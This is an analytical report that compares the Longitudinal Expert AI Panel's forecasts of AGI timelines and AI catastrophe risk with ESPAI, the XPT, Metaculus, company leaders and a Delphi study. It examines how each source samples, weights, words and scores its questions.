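# How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts compare with other surveys and forecasts of AI

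## The sources and how each produces its numbers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that collects forecasts of AI's capabilities, its adoption and its effects on work and society. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and score predictions, launched it in June 2025. FRI plans to run a new round, which it calls a wave, about once a month for at least three years. The respondents are AI experts, members of the US public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

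Several sources of AI forecasts predate the panel. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). FRI itself held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. Volunteers on the website Metaculus continually update forecasts on many AI questions. The heads of AI companies say in interviews and essays when they expect machines to match people. A date or a probability means something different in each of these sources, even when the numbers look alike.

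### LEAP's panel and its weights

FRI sought people a policymaker would be likely to consult. For computer science, it listed top-cited authors and people who had written top-rated conference papers. Its economists are mostly well-cited writers on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of US economists, and people who attend conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, it looked for contributors to the most advanced models and staff of heavily funded AI companies. For policy, it invited researchers at institutions such as RAND and Brookings.

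*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three waves. Across these waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public completed at least one survey. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Most of the members of the public had been especially diligent participants in FRI's earlier studies.

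Most of the experts on FRI's lists did not join. After several expansions the lists held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people completed a survey, about 7%. (The other 59 experts probably came through referrals, since invitees could recommend colleagues.)

With a take-up of 7%, the panel could be quite biased if people with strong views on AI are more likely to answer. FRI tries to correct for this by raking, a standard polling technique that adjusts each respondent's weight until the panel's mix of traits such as age, gender, continent and experience resembles that of the population FRI first set out to invite. The adjustment was large for two of these traits. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement about directing resources to improve the world, made up 14% of the target population but 28% of those who answered wave 1. (FRI applies the label broadly, to anyone whose work focuses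 on AI safety or catastrophic risk.) Weighting reduced their share to 12%, so each of them counts on average for a little less than half a typical respondent. Staff of top AI labs were 18% of the target population but only 8% of respondents, and weighting raised their share to 16%, so each counts about double.

The weights barely changed the headline results, which is somewhat reassuring, but raking corrects only for measured traits. A lab employee who agrees to a monthly survey may differ in unmeasured ways from colleagues who ignored the invitation, and giving that employee more weight also increases the effect of those differences on the results.

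### What a LEAP forecast consists of

LEAP's headline figure is usually the median expert forecast, the middle value when the experts' answers are put in order. For quantities such as a percentage or a sum of money, each forecaster gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. A 25th percentile of 9% means the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will fall below 9%.

For example, the median expert's central forecast is that people will use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030. The median 25th and 75th percentiles are 9% and 28%, which indicates how unsure a typical expert is. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts runs from 9% to 30%, which shows how much the experts disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues calculate that, across all such questions, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total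 variation.

Every question has resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for determining the outcome FRI will judge the forecasts against. For a question about scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the judge is the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, and the criteria cover what happens if Epoch stops reporting or changes the problems. Where no data source exists, the panelists themselves will estimate the true value when the date arrives, and FRI will treat their estimate as the answer.

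For yes-or-no events FRI uses the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The rule for percentiles is also proper, but it is deliberately asymmetric. At the 25th percentile, the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount.

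Experts receive $2,000 for completing a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half that, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, compared with 90 minutes for the median superforecaster and 29 for the median member of the public.

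### Four other ways of getting a forecast

ESPAI surveys far more experts, but from one profession. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of those contacted in 2023 replied, which implies about 18,500 invitations, and the survey has expanded from authors at two venues to authors at six. Differences between rounds therefore partly reflect changes in who was invited.

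Respondents get a flat payment. One reader, commenting under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, estimated that the 2023 payments cost $138,000, or about $50 per person, and suggested that paying a smaller random sample $100 each would do more to reduce the bias from people who don't reply. The results of the 2024 round were not published until 2026. Early that year, the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

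AI Impacts combines respondents' answers to ESPAI into one probability curve and reports the year at which that curve reaches 50% as the headline date, rather than simply taking the median answer. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls this "a complicated aggregate forecast". The forecast is also conditional on science continuing without major disruption, so a war that halted research would not prove it wrong. Different respondents see different wordings of some questions, which can move the dates by a decade or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, cautions that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting.

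The XPT had fewer participants and a much longer process. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, and FRI's accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Rose Hadshar, in a post written jointly with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she also reports there that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI catastrophe, so the split must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The XPT's much-quoted expert estimates of AI risk come from only about 30 of these experts, the AI specialists who answered those questions.

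The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone forecast individually again (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views, despite prizes for persuasive arguments. An XPT median therefore reflects considered views that participants held after hearing criticism, but superforecasters and experts have separate medians, and there is no consensus figure.

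FRI couldn't wait for distant outcomes before awarding prizes, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would predict, and the closest guesses scored best. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Hadshar reports some evidence for this over short periods and little over long ones. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

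Metaculus lets anyone register and forecast, rather than recruiting a panel. The site combines the answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Accurate forecasters earn points and a place in the rankings, and some tournaments award cash prizes. The community prediction changes as people revise their answers, so a quoted figure means little without the date it was read. Because forecasters select themselves, there is no target population to weight their answers towards. The format's strength is that questions have resolution criteria. Sarma and colleagues mention separate criteria for "weak" and "strong" artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

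Unlike the other groups, company leaders aren't surveyed, so they choose when to make a prediction and how to word it. Murphy and colleagues summarize the leaders' position as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but some of the remarks Murphy and colleagues cite are barely forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described 20% annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "one day maybe" AI would help cure all disease. Neither leader gave a probability, and Hassabis gave no date by which his remark could be proved wrong.

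The leaders also have money at stake, and predicting a short timeline helps them raise more. But they see unreleased models and know their own spending plans, which few LEAP panelists do. Sarma and colleagues count them among the credible forecasters but recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Both judgments seem right. A team whose survey of AI researchers was covered by Tech Brew (2025) was harsher, complaining that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views in the field. A leader's statement is better evidence of what someone close to the technology is willing to say in public than of what that person would bet on.

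### Does LEAP escape the faults of earlier surveys?

Murphy and colleagues list five weaknesses in earlier surveys of AI opinion. They designed LEAP to reduce these weaknesses but concede that no survey can fully overcome them.

Most earlier surveys sampled only conference authors, and the people who replied may have differed from those who did not. LEAP's sample is clearly broader, but 7% of the people on its list took part, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023, though LEAP asks for a much bigger commitment. The number of experts completing a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. LEAP's main advance is its weighting, which earlier surveys of AI experts generally lacked.

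Another weakness of a single survey is that it cannot show whether respondents change their minds. LEAP can, because it is a panel, but FRI has only begun to use it this way. FRI repeated a wave 1 question for the first time in wave 8, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). ESPAI can also show some changes, because AI Impacts matched some of its 2022 respondents to their answers from 2016.

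The third complaint is that questions are vague, and LEAP has had this problem too. FRI dropped a question on AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. A more serious problem arose with a question about three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match. The first version of the paper presented the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress "a 23% chance". But the share of panelists who would pick a scenario is different from the probability that it happens. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and that nearly every panelist would recognize whether it had happened, should expect the share to be near 0% or near 100%. That forecaster might answer 25%, the probability-weighted average, or close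 to 0%, the more likely result.

titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated, and recommended asking for the probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its paper and its launch post but maintained that the major findings stood. For most of them that is fair, since they rest on other questions. The contrast between experts and company leaders is more exposed, because the paper used this very question to support it.

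The fourth difficulty is that nobody can check a forecast for 2040 today. LEAP mixes near and distant dates so that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can see who does well early on and give those people's long-range views more weight. The plan is sensible, but *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that when FRI tried the same thing on the XPT, it found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

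The sources also differ in their incentives for effort and honesty. ESPAI pays the same whether an answer is right or wrong, and company leaders receive no prize for accuracy. LEAP and the XPT pay for accuracy, and Metaculus awards points for it. Paying for accuracy is probably LEAP's clearest improvement over earlier expert surveys, though a modest one. The median expert has 44 minutes for five or six questions, or seven to nine minutes each, including the written explanation. Murphy and colleagues also note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe, which would undo some of the benefit of a proper scoring rule.

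The sources are not independent of one another. FRI runs both LEAP and the XPT, and both recruit superforecasters from the same small pool, so agreement between their superforecasters is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. LEAP's computer scientists include authors from the kind of conferences that ESPAI covers. Twenty of its industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, whose leaders make some of the boldest predictions. Sarma and colleagues argue that a shift towards earlier dates across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. It does, but because the sources overlap, it does so by less than the number of methods would suggest.

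| Source | Who forecasts | When | How they answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the US public (waves 1–3) | About monthly since June 2025 | Probabilities or percentiles, with resolution criteria and written reasons | Fee, plus prizes for accuracy and reasons |
| ESPAI | Authors at top AI venues (352 to 2,778 a round) | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Questionnaire, with varied wordings | Flat fee (about $50 in 2023) |
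| XPT | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | June–October 2022 | Individual forecasts before and after team debate | Prizes for accuracy, for predicting others' forecasts and for reasons |
| Metaculus | Any registered volunteer | Continuously | Online forecasts, open to revision, with resolution criteria | Points and rankings, some cash prizes |
| Company leaders | Heads of AI companies | When they choose | Interviews and essays, with loose definitions | None for accuracy |

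## When human-level AI is expected

The central dates for human-level AI in these sources range from 2026 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in definition. Some dates are for desk work only, and others are for all work. Most are for when a machine could do the work, but LEAP's is for when most of its panel would agree that one can.

| Source | What has to happen | Central date |
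|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| XPT, 2022 | One AI system passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation with a skeptical judge | 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) |
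| Metaculus, October 2022 | AI meets the criteria for "weak" or "strong" AGI | 2028 (weak), 2040 (strong) |
| Company leaders, as summarized in 2025 | "Human-level" or "superhuman" AI, loosely defined | 2026–2029 |

### LEAP's date for AGI

In wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in what year this would happen, if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

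- It outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gives an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median expert's central estimate is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a central estimate of 2047.

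A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition requires more skill and sets no cost limit. Panelists probably saw the two-condition version, because the post presents the results as answers to it.

It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not. But 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gives a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the two answers gives rough overall probabilities:

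- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058.

This calculation is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance this century. If the most confident expert also expects it soonest and the least confident expects it latest, the second expert gives the median answer to both questions and multiplying the medians works. But if the most confident expert expects it around 2070 and the least confident around 2040, the three experts' chances of AGI by 2050 might be 19%, 40% and 24%. The median is then 24%, although multiplying the medians still gives 40%.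 FRI could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

Panelists could also take some years after the technology arrives to agree that it has, since they may argue about whether a system qualifies. The later dates depend on a panel that may no longer exist by then.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) occurs when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, AI Impacts excludes work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and tells respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

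In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, even though the two definitions sound almost the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports a gap of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

Nobody knows why respondents expect FAOL 69 years later than HLMI. The HLMI question tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question doesn't. That could explain some of the difference, but respondents would have to expect a lot of disruption, such as wars and bans, for it to explain all of it. The FAOL question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents have named a job they think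 will be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem much further away than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may assume that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines.

The last of these misreadings is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question tells respondents the opposite. If RAND's fact-checking missed this mistake, some researchers who answered the questionnaire quickly probably made it too.

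One response is to pool the two sets of answers instead of treating HLMI as the headline result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for the 2023 data and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It rates pooling as having a high impact on how people understand the survey but expresses only moderate confidence that it is an improvement. Pooling stops readers from quoting the HLMI date of 2047 without the other answer, but it averages two numbers that may be about different things.

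The forecast also depends on the format of the question. Half of the 2023 respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away, in about 2040, for people who named years, and 34 years away, in about 2057, for people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts does not know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight to get the 2047 date.

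These effects make it hard to compare ESPAI with other surveys and forecasts, but they matter less for comparisons between its own rounds, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023 it fell by 13 years, to 2047, and the FAOL date fell by 48, from 2164 to 2116. The wider invitations in 2023 probably don't explain the change, because authors from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest. The release of ChatGPT between the two rounds is a more likely cause.

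The shift is still odd, because respondents also forecast 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, and those dates moved earlier by an average of only one year, with 11 of the 32 moving later. Most of these tasks were expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to fall. But a researcher who now expects machines that can do everything more than a decade sooner might be expected to revise the task forecasts more. Many respondents seem to have based their HLMI dates on a general impression of the field rather than on adding up what machines still can't do.

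For the 2024 round, AI Impacts chose the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations moved earlier again.

### Similar dates for different targets

LEAP's 2050 forecast for AGI and ESPAI's 2047 forecast for HLMI differ more than their dates suggest, because HLMI is mostly the harder target. It covers every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to do desk work, can fail at 10% of it and can cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's definition is stricter in some ways, since the system must be on sale, beat a 90th-percentile professional and convince most of the panel. Still, someone who expects machines to do all work by 2047 should usually expect them to do most desk work sooner.

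On that reading, LEAP's experts are the more cautious group, and by more than the headline dates suggest. Their unconditional median is in the late 2050s, even though they answered two and a half years later, after a lot of progress. They also named years, the format that produced the earlier date of about 2040 in ESPAI.

Comparing LEAP's AGI forecast with ESPAI's forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reverses the conclusion. LEAP's experts then expect AGI about sixty years before ESPAI's respondents expect full automation. The two forecasts are compatible, because robots that can do every manual job could take decades longer than software that can do office work. Which group expects faster progress depends on how ESPAI's respondents understood the questions, which isn't known. If they took "task" to exclude physical work, HLMI is close to LEAP's AGI and the groups disagree by perhaps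 ten or fifteen years.

### The XPT and Metaculus

In the XPT, participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Using one named judge avoids the need for a detailed definition, but it also means that people are partly forecasting Bostrom. For 2100 the question can hardly be taken literally. Hadshar gives these medians:

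| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The numbers of experts are tiny, and five AI specialists are not enough to represent the field.

Another XPT question used a set of tests instead of a judge. Forecasters predicted when a single AI system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which a questioner tries to tell the machine from a person), answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median expert said 2046.

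Definitions had a large effect here too. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, though they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI exists by 2050, twenty years earlier. Some of the gap may come from who answered, since 78 superforecasters took the follow-up survey and only about 30 had answered the Bostrom question. The follow-up also offered no reward for accuracy. But the simplest explanation is that many of them could imagine Bostrom saying AGI exists while most people still have jobs.

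In 2022, superforecasters were much more skeptical than experts about AGI by 2050. In LEAP's 2026 wave, they give the same probability as experts for this century, and their central year is three years earlier than the experts'. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2047, about double what the XPT's superforecasters gave for 2050. The questions differ, so the exact size of the increase means little, but a change in definition alone seems unlikely to have closed the whole gap between superforecasters and experts.

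Metaculus forecasters already expected earlier dates in 2022. On October 31 that year, the day the XPT closed, the community's median dates were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. One XPT team noted at the time that the site's date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier in a matter of months. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of this kind had shortened from about 50 years ahead to about five by 2025, even where the criteria included robotics. That implies a date of around 2030, about 20 years before LEAP's central year.

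Different definitions could again explain part of this gap. Both Metaculus questions depend on capability thresholds, and a system can pass a set of tests without being able to do 90% of the work in every office job. But definitions can't explain all of the gap, because the XPT's superforecasters also answered a question based on tests, at the same time, and their median was twenty years later than Metaculus's date for strong AGI.

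### Company leaders and their staff

The leaders' dates are the earliest and the hardest to establish. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues summarized them as 2026–2029. A few months later, Sarma and colleagues summarized them as one to four years away, or roughly 2027–2030. Both ranges are secondhand summaries without probabilities. Some of the leaders' best-known remarks include no date, such as the warning from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about "whole classes of jobs going away".

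There is better evidence on what AI companies' employees think. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with US adults. It found that 91% of staff, but only 39% of the public, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

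This makes it less likely that leaders are just talking up their companies to investors, because people inside at least one of those companies seem to believe something similar. But the study isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic published it, its staff stand to gain if the company succeeds, and people who expect rapid progress are presumably more likely to work there. The staff were also answering about their own jobs, while LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation. An engineer who expects AI to do 80% of an AI company's engineering by 2030 could still think AI is a decade away from meeting that definition.

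### LEAP's "rapid progress" result

Murphy and colleagues originally contrasted experts with company leaders using the wave 1 question about three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

The average expert's figure of 23% for this scenario is, as noted earlier, a predicted share of panelists rather than a probability. The average forecast for "slow" was 28%, which leaves 49% for "moderate". To turn a share into a probability, it's necessary to know how the forecaster expects the panel to behave. If *p* is the forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway, then:

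expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The same answer of 23% is then consistent with very different beliefs:

| Would choose "rapid" if it happens (*a*) | Would choose it anyway (*b*) | Implied probability (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The share and the probability match if the forecaster trusts the panel completely, as in the first row, or if the errors expected in each direction cancel out. All of this assumes that forecasters did the calculation, but titotal reports that one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question. So the 23% can't be converted back into a probability, even roughly.

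FRI chose this odd format because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and a vote by the panel gives FRI something to score forecasts against. But FRI could still have added the direct question titotal recommended, along with one on how many panelists would agree if progress really were rapid. The AGI question in wave 8 is better designed. It still relies on the panel's judgment, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the answer is the probability of a specific event.

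Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that even the survey's slow scenario was extremely ambitious. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have pushed their other answers upward.

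One LEAP author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The author added that some people had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply addresses the missing option but not the possible effect of the label. FRI could measure that effect only by giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

Bouchard overstated the slow scenario by calling it nearly AGI or AGI outright. Its software requirements now look modest. By May 2026 the evaluator METR had measured an AI model succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, and the scenario requires success on only half of the longer jobs. Its robotics requirements are harder to meet. Bouchard notes that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, though the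 scenario's robots should arrive sooner because they are slow and need human help. The main problem is that the scenario combines easy and hard achievements, so a panelist who expects excellent software and poor robots has no obvious choice.

By December 2, 2025, FRI had made a correction, but only to its description of the result. The author who replied to Bouchard largely defended the question's design.

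The contrast with company leaders no longer depends on this question. If the median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, the chance by 2029 must be lower, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. Leaders who say "human-level" may mean something weaker, but unless it is much weaker, most LEAP experts think the leaders' forecasts are too early by a decade or more.

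## How likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be

Estimates of the risk from AI vary even more than estimates of when AGI will arrive, and again much of the variation comes from what people were asked. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause a major harm event by 2050, for which 50 deaths are enough, but only a 2% chance that it will cause a global catastrophe by then, which requires more than 800 million deaths.

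### Disasters short of a global catastrophe

In wave 9 (May 19 to June 10, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Deaths probably account for most of the 62%, since a single plane crash can kill 50 people but it takes a very bad hurricane to do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

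If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters give a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives rough overall chances of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study run from MIT and the University of Queensland, has much more alarming headline figures. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks, each rating the severity of those within their own expertise. Their average probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the risks, assuming that governments and organizations added no new safeguards against AI risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous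 capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the average was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", which leaves out the criteria for monetary losses and intangible harm.

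The financial threshold may be the easiest to reach. In LEAP's wave 9, the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. Five years of such losses would total well over $100 billion. AI would cause only part of that, but a Delphi respondent who added up gradual losses could reach the threshold without imagining any one disaster. LEAP's question is about an event, whereas several of the Delphi risks, such as inequality and environmental harm, build up slowly.

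Most of the difference between LEAP's forecast and the Delphi study's comes from how much harm each requires for an event to count. LEAP's median expert gives a 0.3% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030, and the highest Delphi figure is about 70 times that. But the LEAP panel's estimate is about 16% for an AI event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031.

Both studies use the same financial thresholds, but the Delphi study's death threshold is 20,000 times higher. If only deaths and money counted, the Delphi outcome should be less likely than LEAP's harm event. Yet the Delphi panel gives a single risk a higher probability than LEAP's experts give to all AI-driven events together. Intangible harms and gradual losses may explain the remaining gap, and so may the Delphi study's use of averages, since LEAP reports medians.

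The Delphi figures also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring such a high probability from their results, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

### The death of a tenth of humanity

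LEAP and the XPT both asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This allows a much closer comparison:

| Forecasters | When | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (88 people) | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts (30 people) | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Metaculus (10% fall in population) | 2022 | – | – | 3.99% |
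| LEAP experts | 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) includes LEAP's overall figures and introduces a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The median forecast of four leading models is a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, close to the forecasts of the XPT's AI experts. This is weak support for the experts' forecasts, because the models have probably learned from published forecasts, including the XPT's. The models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

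The forecast risk of an AI catastrophe is about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, the ratio FRI cites, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

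The Metaculus question is a looser match because it concerns a catastrophe "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode", which some forecasters may have taken to exclude deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Its forecast of 3.99% still falls between those of the XPT's two groups and is close to LEAP's 5%.

### Does the gap between experts and superforecasters reappear?

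In the XPT, AI experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. In LEAP, however, superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a slightly higher probability than experts did.

That isn't enough to conclude that the two groups now agree about catastrophes. In the XPT, the gap between them was wider for nearer dates and worse outcomes. The experts' forecast was 35 times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2030, and 200 times for extinction by 2030. Two people can agree that AI will cause an accident that kills 50 people and still disagree about whether it could kill 800 million. FRI's summary of wave 9 gives the experts' median for the larger event but not the superforecasters', so it doesn't show whether the two groups agree about it.

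LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, while the XPT's AI experts put it at 12% and its superforecasters at about 2%. LEAP's figure is almost exactly halfway between the XPT's two figures in terms of ratios, and the same is true of the forecasts for 2050.

Differences in wording probably don't explain why LEAP's experts are less worried than the XPT's. The catastrophe is the same size in both questions, although LEAP's requirement that AI cause it "directly" might lower the figures a little. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported that AI advanced faster after 2022 than either XPT group expected. If anything, that should have made experts more worried by the time of LEAP's survey.

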